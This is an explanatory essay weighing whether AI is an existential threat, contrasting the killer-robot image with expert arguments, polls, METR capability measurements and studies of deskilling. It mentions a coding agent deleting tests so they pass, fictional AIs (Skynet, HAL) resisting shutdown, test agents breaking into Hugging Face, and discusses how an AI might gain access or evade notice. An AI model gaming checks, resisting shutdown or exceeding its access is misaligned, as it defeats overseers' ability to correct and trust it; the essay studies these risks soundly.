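# Is AI an existential threat? The main public arguments, and how the risk differs from killer robots

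## What "existential threat" means, and what the killer robot image assumes

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise take human thought, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or writing another program. Some of the scientists and executives who build the most capable AI systems believe that the technology could end human life. On 30 May 2023, they signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

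Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two computer scientists whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, signed the statement. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head three leading AI companies. *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, a post from the day of the release, also mentions executives from Microsoft and Google and notes that Meta was absent. More than 100 professors of AI also signed.

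The statement's signatories are prominent, but its text gives no probability, no date and no account of how everyone would die. A signature shows that a person ranks the danger with nuclear war as a global priority, but it shows little about what that person expects to happen. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, listed "disempowerment" with misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, separate from the threat to human existence. But the philosophers who gave the debate its vocabulary count a permanent loss of human power as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survived.

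### Extinction, catastrophe and the philosophers' older word

Extinction means the death of every human being. "Existential" is a looser term. The sceptical essay *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat* points out that in everyday use the word conveys a threat to the survival of a country, a civilisation or the species, and people have applied it to asteroids, overpopulation, ISIS and Vladimir Putin.

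In the technical sense, an existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. This meaning goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's later, shorter definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts such catastrophes by what remains afterwards: a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, or one whose civilisation is intact but stuck for ever in a terrible form.

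In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects defining such a catastrophe simply as extinction, even though extinction is much easier to recognise. Humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually run down, so the catastrophe has to be dying out too early. Bostrom adds that if people altered themselves so much that biologists no longer counted them as *Homo sapiens*, the species would be gone but perhaps nothing bad would have happened. Both he and Ord therefore count any descendants people might have as part of "humanity".

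"Existential" also has an older sense, from the branch of philosophy that asks what it is to live as a human being. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits uses the word this way in Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* (2023), where he argues that the danger is existential but not apocalyptic.

Whether a forecast counts as an existential threat can depend on which of these meanings a person has in mind. Suppose someone uses an AI system to design a virus that kills everybody. That is both extinction and an existential catastrophe. Suppose instead that a ruling clique uses AI to watch and police the whole planet so thoroughly that no one can ever remove it from power. That is an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, but it isn't extinction, because nobody has to die. Now suppose a few hundred million people end up like a manager who has let software choose her staff for twenty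 years and can no longer judge an applicant herself. Humanity still survives with its future open, so this is existential only in the philosophical sense.

A very large disaster can also fall outside all three. A war that killed half of humanity would be the worst event in history, but if the survivors rebuilt, it would be neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe. People who argue about whether AI is "an existential threat" often disagree about this threshold before they disagree about AI itself.

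### Four terms for the machines

A model is the trained core of an AI system. Its behaviour comes mainly from billions of numbers that an automatic process has adjusted using text, images or other data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote by hand. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or a code terminal, to complete a task.

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. This example is trivial, but it shows what worries people, which is a capable system pursuing a slightly wrong goal with no ill will involved.

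Superintelligence means an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defined it more strictly in an interview with Yascha Mounk, as an AI that outperforms them at every mental task. Neither definition requires a body, feelings or consciousness.

### From Čapek's factory to Skynet

The idea of the killer robot is older than the electronic computer. The Czech writer Karel Čapek published his play *R.U.R.* in 1920 and introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. His robots are made of artificial flesh in a factory and sold as cheap workers, and governments soon arm them as soldiers. A scientist at the factory makes some of them more like people. They come to resent their masters, organise, and kill every human except a builder, whom they spare because he works with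 his hands as they do.

Most of the later image is there already, and James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) gave it its modern form, a metal skeleton with red eyes and a gun. The sequel followed in July 1991. Riley Curtin observes in *Apocalypse Delayed* that audiences remembered the apocalypse and the dangerous machines but mostly forgot the sequel's other story, in which a reprogrammed android protects a boy and learns not to kill.

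The killer robot image rests on four assumptions. First, the danger has a robot body, which people can see coming and shoot at. Second, the robot is driven by hatred or resentment, as a human enemy might be, and it usually acquires that motive at the moment it becomes conscious. Third, the conflict is an open war with two sides and a front. Fourth, the war starts suddenly, when machines that obeyed people the day before attack them.

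The Terminator films support these assumptions less than their posters do. The villain is Skynet, a network of military computers with no body. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that this new and powerful network was in charge of the country's defence, came to see all people as a threat, and decided to exterminate them "in a microsecond". The second film is more sympathetic to Skynet. The government puts it in charge of strategic defence, and it learns at a growing rate until it becomes self-aware at 2:14 in the morning on 29 August 1997. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then launches American missiles at Russia because the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home.

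Skynet does most of its killing with nuclear weapons that people had built, armed and connected to a computer. The androids come later, to hunt survivors. The opening narration of Terminator 2 puts the dead at three billion, about half of the people then alive, and the survivors eventually beat the machines. Skynet's attack is therefore not an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, provided that the survivors manage to rebuild.

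The Terminator script includes awakening, suddenness and open war, but not hatred. Skynet fights because its operators are about to turn it off, which would stop it from carrying out its task. Researchers call staying switched on an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it helps to reach another goal, as money can. The open war is there mainly for the story, because a quick victory would not fill a film.

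### Whether the comparison misleads

People who warn about AI mostly dislike comparisons to *The Terminator*. In March 2021, on the podcast *The Weeds*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from the second film to his colleague Kelsey Piper and asked her whether that was for real. Piper answered that the risk does not look much like the film, and that stories of robots that develop "a deep loathing for humanity" and arrive with guns had damaged serious work. She said that people who picture such robots reasonably find the whole subject ridiculous, and that the cigarette company Philip Morris was a better comparison. In 2018 the writer Sam Harris had dismissed armies of malicious robots as a straw man, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of AI takeover, complained of journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

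A pseudonymous writer, skluug, answered Piper in an essay titled *AI Risk is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not*. It argues that the film's plot and the real concern both rest on the premises that people may one day create an AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. The essay also uses the dialogue about Skynet's motives to show that the films do not contain the "hatred" that critics object to. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills for a reason similar to Skynet's, because the crew's plan to disconnect it would endanger the mission.

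skluug also suspects that embarrassment does much of the work. Advocates fear that they will sound crazy, so they deny the resemblance and go on to describe machines that kill everyone, which leaves the listener confused or suspicious. Nor do the supposedly subtler scenarios always lack weapons. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in an article that rejected the Terminator comparison, described a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek "influence", and took this to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that he counted control of the military as a central example.

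Yglesias came to the same view in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, but he thinks the useful comparison is with Skynet starting a nuclear war, which happens off screen. He thinks the strong android with a shotgun, which gets most of the screen time, doesn't illustrate the risk, and that anyone who believes this is the worry will "understandably think I'm an idiot". He also criticises a BBC article that reassured readers that AI was a long way from being able to control a body. Yglesias calls that a red herring because a computer can obviously fire a missile, and he thinks the question is whether a machine could come to learn and plan as Skynet does. He also credits the films with some political sense. The heroine blows up the company developing Skynet, but the third film reveals that she has only delayed it, because rival armies still want such systems.

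In a follow-up post, the essay's author said the most glaring hole in the original argument was its failure to deal with "the misleading prominence of killer robots". Readers had pointed out that the films teach people to look for danger in androids, when the danger would lie in the intelligence itself. They added that watching humans win fights against robots for two hours is poor preparation for an opponent that would not give them the chance to fight. The author accepted that a takeover by humanoid robots is particularly unlikely, but still modestly defended the image because people can picture it, while a comparison with a tobacco company may bring nothing to mind. The author also conceded that it had been too idealistic to accuse critics of the comparison of dishonesty.

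The remaining dispute is smaller than the titles suggest. The essay is right about what the films depict, and Piper's summary is wrong. But Piper has the better case about what most people remember from them, and both of her opponents eventually conceded this. The participants had only impressions, not experiments, about whether the comparison wins or loses listeners. Weapons that select their own targets exist and raise their own problems, but they are a separate subject from an AI that escapes its operators' control, and the film's imagery makes the two easy to confuse.

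### What the public fears

The killer robot image still comes up when people talk about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, mentioned *The Terminator* unprompted when reporters followed up an Associated Press-NORC poll in October 2026. But his main worry about AI was a line of self-driving trucks on Interstate 35 and the loss of his job.

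He is fairly typical. ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 American adults from 9 to 13 October 2026, with a margin of error of 2 points, or 2.8 on questions that went to only half the sample. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the shares who saw a "high risk" of each outcome as AI grows:

| Outcome | Share who see a high risk |
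|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of adults saw a high risk of extinction. That is a large share, but about half the share who feared for people's ability to decide things for themselves, which is close to the harm Eisikovits describes. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, at 40% compared with 24%.

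Such figures vary widely with the wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. A person can be somewhat concerned that something could potentially happen without thinking it likely. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in early summer thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of the sample named AI as one of their two top issues. Most of those who expected extinction therefore ranked at least two other issues above AI, which makes it doubtful that their answers were settled forecasts.

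Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose people who use AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

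## Eisikovits's 2023 argument that AI will not end the world

Nir Eisikovits directs the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston. His essay appeared on 5 July 2023 in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, and Scientific American reprinted it a week later. The extinction statement had been published five weeks before the essay, and ChatGPT had been released seven months before it. Executives and researchers had begun to give their "P(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, though people define that catastrophe differently.

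In *AI Ethics at UMass Boston*, Eisikovits and Stubbs (2025) discuss how the centre came to work on AI, and Eisikovits calls himself "a bit of a techno skeptic". He and his colleague Dan Feldman have been asking what would be left to worry about if someone solved fairness problems such as biased algorithms.

Set out as numbered premises, his argument against catastrophe is this:

1. The harms AI has done so far, such as deepfakes, voice-cloning fraud and biased decisions about loans and jobs, are serious but not cataclysmic.
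2. COVID-19 and nuclear weapons have done far more damage, and AI is nowhere near being able to do damage of that kind.
3. Existing AI carries out specific tasks. It cannot decide on a goal and then plan the subordinate goals that lead to it.
4. AI has no autonomous access to enough critical infrastructure to cause such damage.
5. Fears of an AI catastrophe are therefore "overblown and misdirected".

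He also claims that today's AI is already an existential danger in the philosophical sense, because it can wear away abilities and experiences that people consider essential to being human. His examples are everyday judgement, chance encounters and critical thinking.

In one scenario Eisikovits rejects, someone asks an AI system to get a table at a popular restaurant, and the system shuts down mobile networks and traffic lights so that nobody else can get there. He calls such stories science fiction. The system would have to work out that shutting these down would help it get the table, and it would also need access to them. A critic of the essay has to answer him on both points.

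### Past deaths and future risk

The essay accurately describes the harms AI was causing in 2023. Russian operatives had probably used an avatar of former Ukrainian president Petro Poroshenko to draw the Kremlin critic Bill Browder into an embarrassing conversation, and criminals were cloning voices for scams and robberies. No AI system has since killed people on the scale of a pandemic. But in all of Eisikovits's examples, either people misuse a tool or the tool reproduces prejudices in its training data. None involves a system that works against its operators, so the examples are poor evidence about whether a later system could.

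Eisikovits compares AI with other dangers by citing almost 7 million deaths from COVID-19 and probably more than 200,000 in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. These are past deaths, while the statement he is answering concerns a future risk. Its signatories said that preventing extinction from AI should be as high a priority as preventing pandemics, not that AI had already done as much harm as one.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr spent part of 1944 trying to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt to prepare for international control of the atomic bomb. Nuclear weapons had killed nobody by then. The first test came in July 1945, and the bombing of Hiroshima three weeks later. Anyone who judged the danger by deaths so far would have called Bohr's fear overblown and told the two leaders to worry about influenza first.

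Eisikovits does not keep to this test himself. He counts the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 among the effects of nuclear weapons because it brought the world "to the brink of annihilation". The crisis belongs on his list because of what nearly happened, and the signatories were asking people to think about AI in the same way.

The example of 1944 shows only that a count of past deaths can't settle whether a technology is dangerous, because the danger depends on what the technology will be able to do. Eisikovits half accepts this when he writes that AI is "nowhere near gaining the ability" to do such damage, a claim about capability that he supports by citing AI's lack of planning and lack of access. But the example doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Physicists had run a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, and they could estimate how much energy a bomb would release. People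 who warn of extinction from AI have no comparable calculation, and many technologies have frightened people without going on to kill large numbers of them.

### Whether AI systems can plan

The best-known measure of how much an AI system can do by itself is the 50% time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

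METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it records how long they take when they succeed. It then gives the AI model a set of tools and six attempts at each task. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human needs. In simplified form, the curve is

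P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a person, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

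When Eisikovits wrote, the leading model was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Its horizon was about 3.5 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded horizons for other models: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT; 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024); three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025); and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 270 times that of GPT-4 three years earlier.

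Tasks of that length require planning. METR's typical example is repairing a complex program in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. To succeed, a model has to set intermediate goals, check whether it has reached them, and change them when it has not. Eisikovits's statement that AI was far from planning subordinate goals was reasonable about GPT-4 but is wrong about the best models of 2026, at least when they work on software.

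Eisikovits also wrote that AI cannot "decide on" goals, and this part of his claim still holds in METR's tests, where people choose the task. But AI could cause harm without choosing its own goals. In the restaurant story, a person asks for the table, and the harm comes from the steps the system picks to get it.

### How much the time horizons can prove

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* repeats METR's caution about noise while describing the excitement over the Mythos result, which some people on X took as a sign that AI was "taking off". Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few harder ones to find its limit. David Rein of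 METR stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

Even the older figures depend on how METR sets up the tests. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, the numbers shifted somewhat, although most stayed within the earlier margins of error.

The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises at all. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth after GPT-4 falls within that easier range, so the figure of 270 exaggerates how much the models improved, but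 the growth from half an hour to many hours falls outside it.

A more serious objection is that the tasks are unlike most of what people do. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's results about whether AI will replace workers or endanger humanity. He cites differences from real work that METR's own researchers had listed. A computer can score every task. No task involves other agents who might cooperate or compete, few require using a scarce resource carefully, and very few have a penalty for mistakes.

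These differences matter more for catastrophe than for office work. A system trying to gain power against people's wishes would face opponents who could notice and respond, and one mistake might expose it. Success at well-specified programming tasks is weak evidence that a model could succeed at this. Still, "almost nothing" is too strong, because Eisikovits made a general statement about what AI could not do, and the tests contain many cases of AI now doing it.

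Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that the trend doesn't hold outside the tests. Using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI, he finds that the systems handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. The length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time inside the company grew between June and October 2026, but far more slowly than extrapolations of the chart predicted. These data count against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but they don't restore the claim that AI can't plan, and Naam calls the real capabilities impressive.

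METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's tests of abilities that could speed up AI research, and add that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

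This result partly supports Eisikovits. He wrote that AI carried out specific tasks "rather than making broad judgments", and three years later that gap remains. A plausible reason is that developers have made much of their recent progress with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as when someone chooses a new direction for research. A long campaign to take control of a society would present the same difficulty, but breaking into a computer does not.

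### What AI systems can reach

In the summer of 2023, most people used AI through a chat window. It produced text, and a person had to act on that text before anything else happened. Eisikovits could fairly say that AI had no autonomous access to "sufficient parts of our critical infrastructure".

Developers now routinely connect models to tools through a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to other software and returns the results for use in the model's next step. METR runs its tests this way, sometimes with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. A model connected this way, called an agent, can read and change files and run programs. If its user allows it, it can also search the web, send messages and log in to other services. It can usually do whatever the account it runs under can do, so an engineer who starts an agent while logged in to her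 company's servers may have given it access to those servers too.

Editing a company's code still requires far less access than controlling a city's traffic lights. Eisikovits wrote of "sufficient" access, and his premise remains true in the sense that no AI system has shown that it can control enough infrastructure to kill people on the scale of COVID-19. But the premise is much less secure than it was, because it depends on how many permissions companies and users decide to give. They have a commercial reason to give more, since an agent that needs approval for every step saves less work.

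A system can also get access that nobody gave it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face isn't a power grid, but the break-in shows a weakness in Eisikovits's argument. Eisikovits treats access as something AI either has or lacks, separate from its ability to plan. A system that plans well and knows about computer security can find a way past a restriction, so the two obstacles in the restaurant story can weaken together.

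### Current systems and future systems

Eisikovits was writing about AI as it was in 2023. He discusses "existing AI applications" and says his philosophical danger comes from AI "in its current form". Most of the essay holds up as a description of that year, and its central judgement held up for some time afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, judged that current systems could not cause loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that affect them. When the report appeared in February 2026, METR's horizons had already grown from minutes to hours.

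Bengio had also signed the extinction statement in 2023. A person can consistently believe that today's systems could not escape human control and that preventing later ones from doing so should be a global priority. The statement has no date, and what GPT-4 could do in July 2023 has little bearing on a risk that might arise in 2035. Suppose someone put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% over the next fifty years. Learning that current models cannot plan a car bombing should hardly change that number, because the person probably assumed it from the start.

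Eisikovits's conclusion that catastrophic fears are "overblown" therefore follows only if he adds the premise that the dangerous abilities will take a long time to arrive. His phrases "nowhere near" and "far from" suggest this premise, but he gives no reason to believe it, and the growth in AI's planning ability since he wrote is evidence against it.

Any of several additions would repair the argument. He could show that progress will stop before AI systems become dangerous. The weak results on judgement offer some support for this, but according to a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, which Newsroom America mentions, AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. He could argue instead that people will keep capable systems away from anything vital and that these systems will be unable to gain access by themselves. Or he could accept that AI will have both the ability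 and the access to cause a catastrophe, and explain why it still wouldn't, perhaps because developers will have learned to prevent misalignment or because power over the world takes more than intelligence. It might also be enough to show that there will be clear warnings and time to act on them.

Some later sceptics leave a similar gap. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) responds to two forecasts from 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The paper argues that nobody has observed the steps that lead to catastrophe in these forecasts. This is a good reply to anyone who says the process is well under way, but a weaker one to people who expect those steps in the next few years and want to act before they happen.

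### His case in 2026

Eisikovits returned to the subject on 30 May 2026, in a public debate with James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist at the same centre. Hughes is usually the optimist about technology on the podcast they present together, but this time he argued that AI might end the human race. Their *Live from Cambridge* describes Eisikovits as worrying "less about civilization-ending scenarios", which is milder than his assurance in 2023 that AI "won't blow up the world".

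According to the summary in Long Now Boston's *AI and existential risk* (2026), Eisikovits began by criticising the people who give the warnings. He compared Geoffrey Hinton to the craftsmen Socrates complained about, who had mastered their own trade and then presumed to speak about everything else. Hinton's Nobel Prize for work on neural networks does not show that he can predict what AI will do. Eisikovits also suggested that talk of doom was partly self-aggrandisement and partly good marketing. This is a fair reason not to treat a list of famous signatures as proof. The signatories may still be right, though, and philosophers have no special record as forecasters either.

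His other two points were about the world, and they come closer to supplying what the essay lacked. He said that people who fear AI overestimate how much worldly success comes from raw intelligence. He also said that an AI catastrophe would need "boots on the ground", and that even a very capable model would have to complete a long series of steps, any of which could easily fail. Neither point depends on what current models can do, so both could apply to future ones.

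The argument from fragile steps has some force. If a plan has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds only about 11% of the time. But this assumes that the planner gets one attempt at each step and that failures are independent. With two independent attempts at each step, the figure rises to about 66%. However, a failed attempt might alert people, who would then make the next one harder. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the two sides would have to argue about how many routes to catastrophe there are, how often a system could try, and whether anyone would notice in time. The break-in at Hugging Face, less than two months after the debate, is relevant to that last question.

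Hughes thought AI could be dangerous without having wishes of its own. He said that AI systems reflect the interests of the companies and users behind them, and that a tool with the power of a nuclear weapon is dangerous in anyone's hands. Eisikovits answered that if he had a hundred minutes to worry, he would spend 99 on nuclear weapons themselves and none on AI.

They agreed about what they called existential risk with a small "e", the slow erosion of how people live. Eisikovits explained it with *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He fears that the astronaut Dave will come to prefer HAL's endless patience and made-to-order films to the company of his crewmates, not that HAL will refuse to open the spaceship's doors.

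## Evidence on the danger Eisikovits names: loss of judgement, chance encounters and critical thinking

The slow erosion that worries both Eisikovits and Hughes should be easier to study than extinction, because it ought to have begun already. Eisikovits's 2023 essay cited no measurements for its three examples. Since then, researchers have watched doctors, programmers and students work with AI and then without it, and some of the results support him.

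Most of this research concerns deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice once a machine does the work. Researchers usually test for it by taking the machine away. That shows whether people do worse without the tool, but they may still do better overall with it. A driver who relies on satellite navigation may navigate poorly without it and still arrive on time more often than she used to. The lost skill matters to her only if the device is missing or wrong, or if she valued finding her own way for its own sake.

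### Judgement

In an interview reported by CommonWealth Beacon, Eisikovits compared judgement to a muscle that people must "use or lose". People exercise it every day when they weigh the details of each case to decide whom to hire, who should get a loan or what to watch, but software now makes many of these decisions for them. He argues that the fewer of these decisions people make, the worse they are likely to become at making them.

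The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can analyse the video and mark anything suspicious on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

Four Polish clinics introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 that doctors did without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier group and 22.4% of the later one. The difference of 6 percentage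 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the tool arrived, they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain the fall over three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Such a lapse of attention might be quicker to reverse than a lost ability.

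The tool may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The fall was also uneven across the doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women but only from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, a change small enough to be chance. Some of the highest rates may have been due to luck that was unlikely to last. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods.

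After the AI tool arrived, the Polish clinics found adenomas in about 24% of all colonoscopies, assisted and unassisted, down from 28.4% before. With the tool on, doctors found them in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which was better than they managed without it in the same period but no better than before it arrived. If the tool caused the overall drop, introducing it lowered the clinics' detection rate.

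That would be surprising, because randomised trials have repeatedly found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which the gain was 8.1 percentage points. They suspect that the trials overstate the gain, because doctors in the comparison groups may have been doing worse than usual after getting used to the tool. Even a real gain might not save many lives. Much of it comes from finding very small growths, and according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that the tools reduce cancer or deaths from it.

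Two other studies did not find the Polish effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of colonoscopies in the three phases. The seven inexperienced doctors did so in 31.9% before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the first and last rates were almost the same.

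Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, because they tested doctors after the tool had been removed for good, whereas the Polish doctors were switching between days with it and days without. But the Pedersen trial could easily have missed a modest loss of skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Beginners would also normally improve over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, which could hide some harm.

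*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also challenges the idea that deskilling appears only while people are still using the tool. It covers a single centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors kept switching between working with and without it, as the Polish ones did. Across 4,712 colonoscopies on matched patients, detection without AI did not decline, and the better doctors went on improving. This study wasn't randomised either, and three years of ordinary practice could mask a loss. Still, the Polish result now looks like an unreplicated warning, and newspapers have given it more weight than it deserves.

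Colonoscopy is also an odd test of Eisikovits's claim, because spotting a growth on a screen takes trained eyes and concentration, whereas choosing between two job applicants means weighing considerations that have no common scale. The accountants in a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, are closer to what Eisikovits had in mind. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that when they lost an automated accounting system after using it for more than a decade, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The muscle comparison fits well here, but the system was not AI and the tasks were routine, so the study is good evidence that automation erodes skills but poor evidence that AI erodes judgement.

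### Critical thinking

In his third example, Eisikovits wrote that ChatGPT was making university writing assignments useless and that teachers would lose a key way of teaching students to think critically. Unlike an accountant who forgets a procedure, a student who never has to build an argument may never learn how. Ke and colleagues, writing in 2026 about medical training, call this problem "never-skilling".

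Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set of experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 Americans online and randomly gave some of them an assistant running on GPT-5. In the first experiment, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip problems without penalty, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up. The second experiment repeated this with small changes, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, the American university admissions test.

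| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is too large because of a flaw that Liu and colleagues point out. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the comparison group but not from the AI group, where the assistant could supply the answers. In the second experiment, they tested everyone beforehand instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer distinguishable from chance, though it was clear again in the reading experiment.

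The AI group missed the practice that the comparison group had just gained by working through a dozen similar problems by themselves, and may also have lost some willingness to make an effort. They would not have forgotten how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. Participants received the same pay whether they were right or wrong, so they had little reason to try hard once the help had gone. The researchers tested them only minutes later and do not know whether the effect lasts for an hour or builds up over years. Their experiments are good evidence that copying answers is a poor way to learn, but they do not show that AI damages the ability to reason.

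Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, has published a similar result. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. All of them could search the web and read the instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. The group with the assistant learned less, averaging 50% on a quiz afterwards compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. On average, the assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

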